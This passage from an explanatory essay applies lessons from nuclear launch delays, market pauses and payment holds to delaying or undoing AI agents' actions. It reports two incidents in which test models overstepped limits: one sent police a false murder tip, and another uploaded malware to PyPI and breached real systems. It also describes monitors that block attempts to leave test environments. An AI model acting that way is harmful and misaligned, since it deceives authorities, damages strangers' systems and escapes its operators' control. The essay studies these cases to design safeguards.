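Ford proposes two ways to make waiting less risky. If the command system could survive an attack, a president could wait to see whether the warning was real without losing the ability to respond. Ford would also use missile defences to defend against a small or accidental attack. Neither measure would be cheap, and neither forces a leader to wait, but together they give a leader less reason to hurry.

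AI might also gain leaders time by interpreting warning data faster than people can, but they might need that time to check its answer against another source. The blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) cautions that people normally don't know how an AI system reached its conclusion, so they can't be certain that it has read the situation correctly. If an AI system saved five minutes of analysis and the organisation shortened its deadline by five minutes, the leader would lose the time for that check.

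### Four conditions for a safe wait

The nuclear dispute suggests four conditions:

1. The option survives the wait, so that whoever waits can still act at the end of it.
2. A rival gains little by moving first.
3. Shortening the wait does not itself provoke anyone.
4. The time yields better information.

The first three factors determine whether waiting is dangerous, and the last determines whether it is worth doing. A missile on a hidden submarine is better suited to waiting than one in a silo.

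| Condition | Missile in a silo | Missile on a hidden submarine |
|---|---|---|
| The option survives | An attack may destroy it within half an hour | The enemy cannot find it |
| A rival gains little by moving first | An attack may remove many warheads | The attacker still faces retaliation |
| Shortening the wait does not provoke | Crews may have to visit hundreds of silos | The crew prepares out of sight |
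| Time yields better information | Only until the enemy's warheads would land | Also after that moment |

An attacker that struck American missile silos first could hope to destroy more warheads than it used. In 1997, according to Blair and colleagues, each Minuteman III missile carried three warheads and each MX missile carried ten. Bailey and Barish thought that a single new Russian missile might be accurate enough to destroy an American missile in its silo. An attack on silos cannot destroy the warheads on a submarine at sea, so the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) sees no comparable pressure to launch submarine missiles on warning.

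A submarine lets a leader use evidence that would arrive too late to inform a decision to launch a missile from a silo. It doesn't give the leader a better view of an attack, because that information comes from radars, satellites and reports on the ground. Half an hour after a false alarm, no warheads have landed, so the leader can be fairly sure there was no attack.

Bailey and Barish warn that even if the submarine survives, an enemy could cripple the leadership before it sends an order, and there might then be no way to command the submarine. Britain's letters of last resort are meant to deal with this. The third condition holds only while a submarine is already at sea, which is why the British government refused in 1998 to keep its boats in port.

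### A payment and a cyberattack

Suppose the online shop's agent asks to pay a packaging supplier £80,000. The invoice is due in three weeks, and the supplier has recently emailed new bank details. The shop can wait from Monday to Thursday and still pay on time, and no competitor gains from the delay. If the finance manager releases the payment early, nobody outside the firm will react. The delay also gives someone time to phone the supplier on a number the shop already had and ask whether the new details are real.

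The wait is safe here because of the due date, but delaying a payment is not always safe. If the supplier will stop deliveries unless the money arrives by five o'clock, the firm can't pay in time after that, so it should make the telephone call at once instead of keeping the usual wait.

Defence against a cyberattack in progress is a harder case. Suppose criminals have entered the shop's network and are encrypting its files for ransom. A security agent on one server notices and asks to disconnect it. Every minute of delay helps the criminals, and after an hour they may have reached the backups, when disconnecting the server will no longer save the business. If staff try to shorten the wait by preparing to shut the criminals out, the criminals may notice and speed up.

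Waiting would still produce better information. The apparent attack might be a new backup program that encrypts files for good reasons, and disconnecting the shop's main server on a busy Saturday could cost a lot of money. The operator is in much the same position as the president with a silo force, because the evidence will improve, but perhaps too late to use.

An AI agent's operator often has an option the president lacks, which is to act quickly but reversibly. The agent could disconnect the server at once, and staff could reconnect it if the alarm was false. Wiping the server or attacking the criminals' own machines should normally wait, because reconnecting a cable would not undo either. The shop can also apply Ford's idea before any attack by keeping a backup disconnected from the network. The backup, like the submarine, would survive the first attack, so the shop would lose less by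 taking time to check.

Some cyberattacks allow a delay. If investigators find an intruder who has been reading emails for months, they may prefer to watch for another day and find every way in before closing any. That is reasonable if they have good grounds to think the intruder won't do something worse in the meantime.

### When competitors do not wait

A firm may accept that delay makes its AI safer and still fear losing business to firms whose AI acts immediately. How much it loses depends on the action. A firm that pays its suppliers within seconds gains almost nothing over one that takes three days. But if two firms' agents are trying to buy the last pallet of a popular toy, the one that waits a day will usually miss out.

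Some invented figures show how this can push a whole market towards haste. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs £100,000, and waiting a day lets staff catch half of these mistakes. Waiting then saves an average of £50 per purchase. If all the other shops wait, a shop that waits loses perhaps £10 per purchase in missed bargains. If the others buy at once, it loses £60 per purchase because they get the best stock.

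Each shop then does best to copy the others. It should wait if they wait, since £50 is more than £10, and hurry if they hurry, since £50 is less than £60. The shops could therefore all end up waiting or all end up hurrying. If they all hurry, they catch fewer mistakes, while the bargains only move from one shop to another. Shops that could trust one another to wait would have good reason to agree to do so.

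An agreement to wait is not enough when other people bear the harm. If customers suffer nine-tenths of the loss from each mistake, waiting saves the shop only £5 per purchase, less than the £10 it could gain by being faster. The shop will therefore hurry whatever its competitors do. A regulator could require everyone to wait, or a court could make the shop pay for the harm to its customers, so that waiting would again save it the full £50.

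Such a rule would be easier to check than a nuclear one, because an auditor can inspect a firm's records without showing them to its competitors, whereas a state has to show its readiness to a rival that might exploit that information. A firm could still evade the rule, for example by splitting one large purchase into fifty that each fall below the limit, so the auditor would need to look for patterns as well as check waiting times.

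States have no regulator above them, but the reductions of 1991 suggest that they can sometimes show restraint without one. President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and some missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with Soviet steps a week later. But Ford points out that the two governments no longer thought they needed most of these weapons. The reductions are therefore weak evidence about whether a government would delay something it considers essential, such as AI that defends its military networks.

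Britain is a better example of one state waiting while others do not, since it regards its force as essential. But Britain is an ally of the United States, and if it can tolerate delay partly because American submarines are ready sooner, its example is less encouraging for a state that would have to wait alone. That state would need networks of its own that could survive a first attack before it could safely make its AI wait.

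## Choosing which AI actions to delay

The British government can apply one delay to its whole Trident force because the force has only one dangerous action to delay, firing its missiles. An AI agent does many kinds of work. In an hour, the online shop's agent might look up 300 orders, correct a spelling mistake on the website, refund a customer and delete a table of old records. Waiting a day before each of these would make the agent useless. Requiring a person to approve every step would also slow it down, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, says such rules will "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The shop therefore has to choose which actions are worth delaying.

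### Four questions about an action

1. Can someone undo the effect in full? Everyone affected should end up where they were before, so restoring the firm's own records may not be enough.
2. How far does the effect spread before anyone notices? An undo window is worthless if it closes before someone sees the mistake.
3. What does an hour's wait cost? For most office work the answer is nothing. For a server under attack it may be the whole business.
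4. Whom does it affect outside the organisation? The firm can't repair other people's systems, and those people never agreed to the risk.

If someone can undo the effect and would notice a mistake in time, the action can run at once, provided the firm keeps the means of undoing it. If not, and an hour's wait costs little, the action should wait. (An hour is only a yardstick for sorting, and the right wait may be longer or shorter.)

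The difficult actions are those that are both irreversible and urgent. The firm should look for a reversible action that does the urgent part of the job, such as disconnecting a server instead of wiping it. If there isn't one, a person has to decide immediately. In borderline cases, possible harm to outsiders should favour waiting, because a firm that counts only its own losses will act too hastily too often. The agent shouldn't be able to take actions that nobody needs.

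Here is how five common actions come out for the shop:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Spread before anyone notices | Cost of an hour's wait | Outsiders affected | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | Yes, if a complete copy exists out of the agent's reach | Grows as staff and customers look for missing records | Usually none | Customers | Hide the data now, erase it later |
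| Paying a supplier | Only while the money is still in the receiving account | One payment, but the recipient can move it on quickly | None if the invoice isn't due | The supplier | Hold large payments and any to new bank details |
| Sending an email | No, once someone has read it | Everyone on the list, within minutes | Usually little | The recipients | Hold mass or sensitive messages |
| Publishing a software package | No, once someone has installed it | Anyone who downloads it | Little, unless it fixes a security flaw | Strangers | Hold |
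| Changing access rights | The setting, yes; what people did with the access, often not | Everything the account can reach | Depends on the direction of the change | People whose data the account can see | Hold new access, remove access at once |

An action's name is often too general to show whether the action should be delayed. If the agent wrongly removes a warehouse worker's access to the order system, she complains and gets it back within minutes. If it wrongly gives a contractor access to the payroll, the shop can reverse the setting just as quickly, but the contractor may already have copied everyone's salary. The two commands may differ by a single word. Similarly, a reply telling one customer that her parcel is late can go out immediately, but a message telling 40,000 people that their accounts are closed should wait.

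### Undoing instead of waiting

Nobody can recall a Trident missile after launch, so people have to correct any mistake beforehand. The argument that an AI system should wait because Britain does depends on the system's actions being irreversible too. Many digital actions can be undone, or could be if a designer planned for it.

Three common methods make an action reversible. With soft deletion, the program marks a record as deleted and hides it but leaves it in place, so restoring it means removing the mark. A backup is a separate copy of the data. Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state. Some methods recover more data than others. If the agent deletes the customer table at 3 p.m. and the last backup dates from midnight, restoring the backup loses fifteen hours of new customer records, which soft deletion would have kept.

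For actions like these, an undo window can be better than a holding period, because few people would carefully read a list of 40,000 names, but a locked-out subscriber will complain the same day.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one deletion in 100 is wrong and each uncorrected mistake costs £1,000. A holding period costs £1 per deletion in lost time and lets staff catch half the mistakes. The average cost per deletion is then £6, made up of £1 for the wait and £5 for the mistakes that get through. If the shop instead deletes at once but keeps an undo window, in which people notice nine mistakes out of ten and each repair costs £50, the average falls to £1.45. The undo window is cheaper as long as people notice more than about 42 per cent of the mistakes before it closes.

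For an action that nobody can undo, the result reverses and delay is the better choice. If one email in 100 is wrong and each mistake costs £1,000, sending at once costs an average of £10 per message, while holding each message first costs £6.

Undo windows also have drawbacks. The shop has to store the hidden records, and a thief who breaks in before the window closes could steal them. A customer who asked the shop to erase her data may object that it hasn't done so. The shop must also prevent the agent from destroying the copy along with the original.

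### STRATUS, a system that undoes failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a set of AI agents around the idea of undoing. STRATUS repairs cloud services, which are programs running across many machines in data centres, where something is nearly always broken. It is meant to work on live systems without a person approving each repair. A repair goes like this:

1. A detection agent finds a fault and scores its severity. The score is a weighted sum of the active alerts, the broken service guarantees and the unhealthy machines. A complete crash scores infinity.
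2. A diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Neither of these agents can change anything.
3. A mitigation agent plans a repair of at most 20 commands. It records the state of the system and runs the commands while no other agent can make changes.
4. The mitigation agent scores the severity again. If the score is no higher than before the repair, the changes stay.
5. If the score is higher or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, the latest first, until the system is back in its recorded state.

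Chen and colleagues prove that, once a repair is over, the severity is never above its original level, however many repairs the agents try. A repair that is kept ends with a severity score no higher than its starting score, and a repair that fails leaves the system exactly as it was. The same argument applies to each later repair, so the result holds for any number of them.

The proof assumes that undoing works perfectly, so STRATUS allows only commands that it has a way to reverse. It rejects some destructive commands and replaces others with safer versions. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup store instead. This makes the first of the four questions a rule that STRATUS enforces.

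In one example from the paper, a repair raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent returns it to 15. Stopping both repairs when the severity first rose would have prevented the successful one too.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of benchmark problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench, using three language models. It repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. Chen and colleagues credit much of this to undoing and retrying, which let the agents try an ambitious repair, see it fail and try something else. A holding period may improve the one attempt the agent makes, but it can't allow this trial and error, because nobody learns from the result until the wait is over.

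The guarantee covers severity only between repairs, so customers would still have felt the faulty program while it was running at severity 30. The score also includes only what the monitoring picks up. If STRATUS hid the records of several thousand of the shop's paying subscribers, every machine might stay healthy and no alert might sound, in which case STRATUS would keep the change. The records would still be in the backup store, but a person would have to notice that they were missing.

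Chen and colleagues acknowledge that actions are still hard to undo perfectly when an application has its own internal state or interacts with the outside world, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. A survey of the field, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), recommends this kind of rollback for AI agents, among other practices, but finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. How well they work in a business is much less certain.

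*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) goes further and proposes a design in which every action an agent takes on its own must be reversible. Taken literally, this rule would stop the shop's agent from answering a customer's email without a person's agreement. The rule is easy to state and audit, but it would be expensive for a firm whose agent mainly writes to people.

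### Effects that do not come back

Restoring a backup can't undo a message that someone has already read. The "undo send" button in some mail programs works only because the program delays sending the message for a few seconds. A follow-up message can correct the facts, but by then the shop's customers may have cancelled their cards or complained in public.

Copied data is similar. If the shop's agent accidentally publishes a file of customer details, the shop can take the page down, but it can't delete the copies that strangers have made. This matters less for a password, which the shop can replace in a minute, than for a home address, which a customer can't easily change.

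A payment can be reversed only while the money is still in the account that received it. If the £80,000 for the packaging supplier goes to a fraudster's account, the bank may be able to freeze it that afternoon. Once the fraudster has withdrawn it, the shop has to rely on insurance or the courts, which can compensate for the loss but don't reverse the payment.

In all three cases the effect has passed to someone the firm doesn't control. A firm can usually reverse an action that stays inside its own systems, if it prepares to, but usually can't reverse one that reaches outside them. The missile comparison applies again to actions that reach outside. Gower advised a Prime Minister with doubts to withhold the order until the last safe moment, and that advice also suits a manager about to approve a mass email.

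Reversible steps can also add up to something irreversible. Suppose the agent gives a contractor access to a folder, moves the payroll file into it and then sends him a routine notice that the folder has changed. The shop could reverse the first two steps, and the notice is harmless by itself, but together the three steps disclose everybody's salary. A firm that classifies each command separately will miss this, so it should also check what the agent's recent steps make possible together.

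### How many actions are irreversible

For a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are individual requests by a model to use a tool, from customers who had connected Claude to their own software. It then had Claude classify each call using the surrounding context. By this rough measure, only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

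By Anthropic's measure, one call in 125 is irreversible. At this rate, an agent that makes 500 calls during a long task would take about four irreversible actions. A delay would be tolerable for those four but not for all 500. Cursor, which makes a tool for AI-assisted programming, similarly reports that only a small share of its agents' actions need a check by its classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. Many of the others are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can do little damage. Cursor's measure differs from Anthropic's because an action may need no review for reasons other than being reversible.

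The 0.8 per cent is still a shaky number to plan with:

- Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. An agent that answers customers' letters might take an irreversible action every few minutes.
- Agents that make many small calls, such as repeated edits to a file, count for more in the sample than agents that make a few important ones.
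- Claude judged each call separately, so the figure can't show how several reversible steps combine.
- Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers had built. A deletion is reversible if there is a backup, and the text around a single call may not mention one.
- Some of the actions may have been simulated, including financial trades and security tests.

These problems bias the estimate in different directions, so the true share could be higher or lower. The study also covers late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to spread into riskier work. A firm would do better to sort a week of its own agent's actions than to rely on the study's average.

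The same study found that 80 per cent of the calls had some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that a person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent. Anthropic treats these as upper estimates because Claude often judged that a person was involved when none was. The study doesn't report how many of the irreversible actions had a safeguard, which would be the most useful figure for designing delays.

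### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Two incidents from 2026 test the four questions. On 18 July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was taking an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model used the form to submit a tip claiming that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page didn't contain a description of the killer.

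Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police checked their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". For the tip, that was partly luck, because a spam filter stopped it when Anthropic's own checks should have.

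Applying the four questions would have easily identified this action as one to delay. A detective can't unread a tip or recover the hours spent following it up. No one noticed the action for ten weeks. Waiting would have done no harm, because it was only a test. The people affected included a murder victim's family.

Anthropic had instead given the model a list of prohibited actions: logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and making destructive submissions. But according to the report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A list like this fails when an agent does something its writers didn't think of. Asking about an action's effects, such as whether anything reaches a stranger, would have covered the form submission even if nobody had foreseen it.

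A holding period would have stopped the tip only if someone had looked at it during the wait. The model submitted the form at 11.27 on a Saturday night. If the form had sat in a queue for an hour and then gone out automatically, it would probably have reached the police website before anyone at Anthropic read it. The company took 72 days to find the submission, so even a week's wait might not have helped without a reviewer assigned to read the queue.

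For this test, blocking would have been better than delay. Nobody needed the tip, so the model could have practised filling in forms without sending them. Telling it not to send them may not be enough, because Fortune reports a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. This restricts readiness, which is much closer to the British posture than a holding period would be.

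### The package uploaded from a supposed simulation

In a more serious case, a much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to break into a fictional company. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment online.

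PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, and the model had used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Anthropic learned of the incident only in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search the records of 141,006 test runs.

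Publication on PyPI could be partly undone, and the package was removed quickly by most standards. But removal didn't delete it from the 15 systems that had already installed it. An hour's holding period before publication would have prevented anyone from installing the package during that hour. The delay would also have been short compared with the test runs in these incidents, which involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

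But Anthropic would have had no reason to set up a holding period, because its staff thought the model was in a closed environment, where publishing a package could do no harm. They would have misclassified the action before reaching the first question. A designer can guard against this by classifying each action by what it would do if the environment were not fully closed, and by placing the delay where traffic would leave for the internet.

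The model's own judgement would have been a poor substitute. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. Anthropic at first treated the incident mainly as an operational failure, but in a longer assessment in September it concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. When researchers reran the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent in the middle of a task therefore shouldn't decide whether its next action has to wait.

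Anthropic tried several monitoring systems on the records of the incidents. One that read the model's reasoning would have missed this case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A person reading the same reasoning during a holding period might have made the same mistake. A reviewer who saw only that the agent was about to publish a package on the real PyPI would have been more likely to stop it.

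Anthropic has chosen automatic blocking over a fixed wait. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Its advantage over a holding period is that it doesn't delay ordinary actions. Anthropic's September assessment says that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but by then Anthropic knew what to look for. A holding period on every publication would give people a chance to catch an action that the classifier had wrongly passed as harmless. Using both makes sense for publishing software to strangers, because it is rare and hard to reverse.

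## Choosing how long to wait

The online shop has decided to hold its mass emails and any payment to new bank details, but it still has to choose whether to hold them for ten seconds, an hour or a week. A futures exchange, American lawmakers and the British government have each had to choose the length of a delay, and their experience is a better guide for the shop than the several days' delay in Britain's Trident posture.

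### Five seconds in a falling market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) puts the fall in the Dow Jones index at 1,010 points, or about 9 per cent. CME runs the exchange where the E-mini is traded, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. When the market is falling fast, each of these sales can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points from the prevailing price, CME's software stops completing trades for a few seconds, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The pause is a holding period, but it applies to every order in the market at once.

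On 6 May the software paused the E-mini for five seconds, starting at 2:45:28 p.m. New York time. The contract was at its lowest price of the day, and it began to climb after the pause. At the average pace of those few minutes, traders would have exchanged about 4,600 contracts during the pause. CME argues that the pause worked by giving buyers time to arrive.

Staff of the American futures regulator gave a more mixed account, according to *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*, a report by the futures trade association FIA. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices quickly returned to normal after the pause. But far fewer orders were waiting near the current price than before the crash, so another large sale could still have moved the market a long way.

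This evidence covers a single event and comes mainly from the company that designed the pause, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. The price of a fund that tracks the same index but trades on the stock exchanges began to rise at almost the same moment. The pause may have caused both recoveries, since share prices tend to follow futures prices, or sellers may have been running out.

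Some individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in Accenture, a consulting firm, 42 seconds after the E-mini's pause began. According to CME Group, orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, and less than two minutes later somebody sold Accenture shares for one cent each. CME had an interest in blaming the share exchanges, but the episode suggests that a pause in one place can make things worse if orders can go elsewhere.

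Five seconds may have been enough because the missing buyers were already watching the market, many of them with automatic trading programs. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after a big news event. People need longer to read the news than a program needs to send an order. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a two-minute pause that applies when a share-index contract moves more than 3.5 per cent within an hour overnight.

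### Days between buying a gun and getting it

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting the gun. The wait is meant to give anger and suicidal impulses time to pass, as they often do.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that stays constant within a state or affects the whole country equally. They also adjusted for income, alcohol consumption, age and other factors.

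They found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent (with a margin of error from roughly 5 to 28 per cent), or 36 deaths a year in an average state.

States choose their own gun laws, so a state might adopt a waiting period just when violence was about to fall for some other reason. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 and created new waiting periods in 19 states that had not chosen them. The estimated reduction was again 17 per cent. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, which suggests that would-be killers did not switch to another weapon.

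The result is less certain than the matching figures make it look. When Luca and colleagues added a separate long-term trend for each state to their other adjustments, the reduction in gun homicides shrank to about 12 per cent. The reduction was also smaller when they weighted all states equally instead of giving large states more weight. They found 7 to 11 per cent fewer gun suicides in their main analysis, but that effect disappeared when they allowed for state trends.

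Other researchers have found a much smaller effect. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effect of waiting periods from the fifth year after a law begins. Its central estimate is a 1 per cent fall in gun homicides, with a plausible range from a 13 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise.

*Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* summarises the research in nearly the opposite way to Luca and colleagues, reporting that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides but that evidence on homicides is limited. It seems reasonable to believe that these waits prevent some deaths, but not to rely on the 17 per cent estimate.

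This evidence is little help in choosing the best length. Luca and colleagues recorded only whether a state had a waiting period, so Alabama's two days counted the same as Tennessee's fifteen. *Trends and Disparities* reports that two to seven days was the most effective range, but most of the laws fall in that range.

The comparison with AI is also inexact. A gun buyer can calm down during the wait even if nobody reviews the purchase, but an AI agent's command will be the same after a week in a queue. The law also delays getting the weapon rather than firing it, so it resembles low readiness more than a holding period.

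The Brady wait also gave the police time to check the buyer's background, a purpose closer to what an AI designer wants. In November 1998 an instant computerised check replaced the federal wait, and many states then dropped theirs. The background check no longer required a wait, but buyers also lost the time to cool off. A firm whose reviewers get faster should shorten its wait too, after making sure that the wait served no other useful purpose.

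### Four business days for a suspicious payment

Britain's rule on suspicious payments is the closest of these precedents to a holding period for an AI agent. It targets frauds in which a criminal tricks people into sending money, so the payment is properly authorised but the reason for it is false. A bank normally has to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, but since 30 October 2024 it has been able to hold a suspicious one until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order.

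The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, expects them to use the time:

- By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has been dishonest. A payment that is merely unusual for the customer does not qualify.
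- The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank.
- It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it, unless the law forbids this or the payer may be part of the fraud.
- If it establishes that the payment should go ahead, it must send the money at once. It can't make a policy of waiting until the fourth day.
- It must cover any interest or late-payment charges that the delay causes.

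The four days are therefore a maximum. Banks do not delay most payments, and they should hold a payment only for as long as their enquiries take.

Nobody has yet published an evaluation that isolates the effect of these holds. Before the rule took effect, the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, said in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) that the plan for monitoring and evaluating the rule could be stronger. The FCA intended to begin with surveys and data that banks supplied voluntarily, including data on how long delays lasted.

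The most relevant study is *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the consultancy Frontier Economics wrote for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. It found that the value of these frauds was about 21 per cent lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But the study excluded the payment holds and attributed much of the fall to another rule, which requires banks to reimburse victims.

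The reimbursement rule began on 7 October 2024, 23 days before the holds, and it applied to the whole market at once. The holds may have contributed to the fall, but it's impossible to tell from the figures by how much.

Four days is probably too short for some frauds if the bank just waits for the victim to notice. According to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they have been deceived, and some scams last for months or years. The hold helps these people only if the bank tells them something that changes their minds. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation also warned that a victim who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank if the first one refuses.

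### What sets the length

| Delay | Length | What has to happen in that time | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in E-mini trading | 5 seconds | Buyers send new orders | One event, with no comparison |
| Handgun waiting period | Typically 2 to 7 days | The buyer calms down, or the police check the buyer | Several studies that disagree about the size |
| British payment hold | Up to 4 business days | The bank reaches the payer and investigates | No separate evaluation yet |

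A four-day delay is nearly 70,000 times as long as a five-second one, but both can be sensible because some errors take much longer to come to light than others. A trading program can respond to a low price in a fraction of a second, while a bank may need days to reach a customer who is travelling. Five seconds wouldn't give the bank enough time, and stopping the futures market for four days would do enormous damage.

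Designers can't use Trident's delay of several days to decide how long an AI agent should wait, because the reasons the British government gave for the delay in 1998 had nothing to do with how quickly anyone would discover a mistaken order. A firm that made its AI agents wait three days because Trident does would have no basis for thinking that was long enough to discover a mistake.

The relevant speed is how fast people find mistakes before an action runs. The shop might know that it usually learns of a wrongly deleted account within a day, but it learns because customers complain that they can't log in. During a holding period those customers still have their accounts, so they don't complain. The shop should time how long its staff take to find a wrong name on the list of accounts the agent is due to delete.

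### A formula for the best wait

A simple model can turn this into a number. It needs five estimates about a type of action:

- p is the chance that an action of this type is harmful.
- H is the cost of the harm in pounds.
- q is the share of harmful actions that review could ever catch, however long it went on.
- r is the rate at which review catches them, per hour.
- c is the cost of each hour's wait.

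If the action runs at once, the expected harm is pH, the chance of harm (p) multiplied by its size (H). If it instead waits t hours for review, some harmful actions can be caught first. In the model, each hour of review finds the same fraction of the catchable harmful actions that remain. After t hours, review has caught 1 − e^(−rt) of them, where r is the hourly rate of discovery and e is about 2.718. This share rises quickly at first and then levels off, because the easy mistakes turn up early.

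Adding the cost of waiting gives the total expected cost:

C(t) = pH[1 − q(1 − e^(−rt))] + ct

The best wait is the one that makes C(t) as small as possible. Another moment of waiting reduces the expected harm at a rate of pHqr × e^(−rt) pounds an hour and costs c pounds an hour. At the start, e^(−rt) equals 1, so waiting is worthwhile only if pHqr is greater than c. The benefit then shrinks as time passes, and the shop should stop waiting when it has fallen to c. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

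t* = ln(pHqr/c)/r

Here t* is the best wait and ln is the natural logarithm. If pHqr is at most c, the best wait is zero.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are all invented. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that each harmful action costs £5 million. Review can catch 80 per cent of harmful actions, at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and each hour of waiting costs £20.

The expected cost of running the action at once is 0.001 × £5 million, or £5,000. At the start, waiting saves £5,000 × 0.8 × 0.5, or £2,000 an hour, which is 100 times the hourly cost of waiting. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, and dividing that by 0.5 gives a best wait of about 9.2 hours.

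By then, review has caught 99 per cent of the harmful actions that it can catch. The expected harm has fallen to £1,040, and the wait has cost £184, for a total of about £1,220. Other waits compare as follows:

| Wait | Expected harm | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £5,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| 1 hour | £3,430 | £20 | £3,450 |
| 4 hours | £1,540 | £80 | £1,620 |
| 9.2 hours | £1,040 | £184 | £1,220 |
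| 24 hours | £1,000 | £480 | £1,480 |
| 4 days | £1,000 | £1,920 | £2,920 |

The first four hours of waiting remove more than two-thirds of the original cost. After a day, further waiting catches almost nothing. A four-day wait costs more than twice as much in total as the best wait, though it is still better than none. Beyond 200 hours, a little over eight days, the shop would do better not to wait at all.

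In this example, waiting somewhat too long adds less to the expected cost than waiting somewhat too briefly. Doubling the best wait adds about £145, and halving it adds about £270.

The formula assumes that every action waits for the full period. If reviewers can release harmless actions as soon as they have checked them, as British banks must, waiting becomes much cheaper. If they clear harmless actions at the same rate as they catch harmful ones, the average wait falls to about two hours and the total expected cost to about £1,080. This works only if haste doesn't lead reviewers to release harmful actions by mistake.

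The wait also has to be counted in hours when somebody is reviewing. If the agent submits an action at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a wait of 9.2 hours ends just after 3 a.m. on Saturday, and the action runs before anyone has seen it. Holding it until 9 a.m. on Monday adds 63 hours, which cost £1,260. With 9.2 hours of review after that, the total expected cost is about £2,480, still half the cost of running the action unread. The British payment rule avoids this problem by counting business days.

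### When nobody can catch the mistake

If review can't catch any harmful actions, q is zero, so pHqr and the best wait are also zero. The expected cost is £5,000 plus £20 for each hour of waiting, so a wait of 9.2 hours would raise it to about £5,180 without preventing any harm.

A longer wait won't help if nobody reads the queue of delayed actions, or if the people who read it can't tell a harmful action from a harmless one. In either case the shop has to improve the review, block the action or accept the risk.

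With the other figures unchanged, review has to catch only slightly more than 0.8 per cent of harmful actions to justify some wait. But if q is 10 per cent, even the best wait, about five hours, reduces the expected cost only from £5,000 to £4,640. Raising q to 80 per cent would save about another £3,400, far more than any change to the length of the wait could.

### How much a wrong estimate matters

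The shop will probably know p only roughly. Suppose that it believes one action in 1,000 is harmful and sets the wait at 9.2 hours, but the true figure is different:

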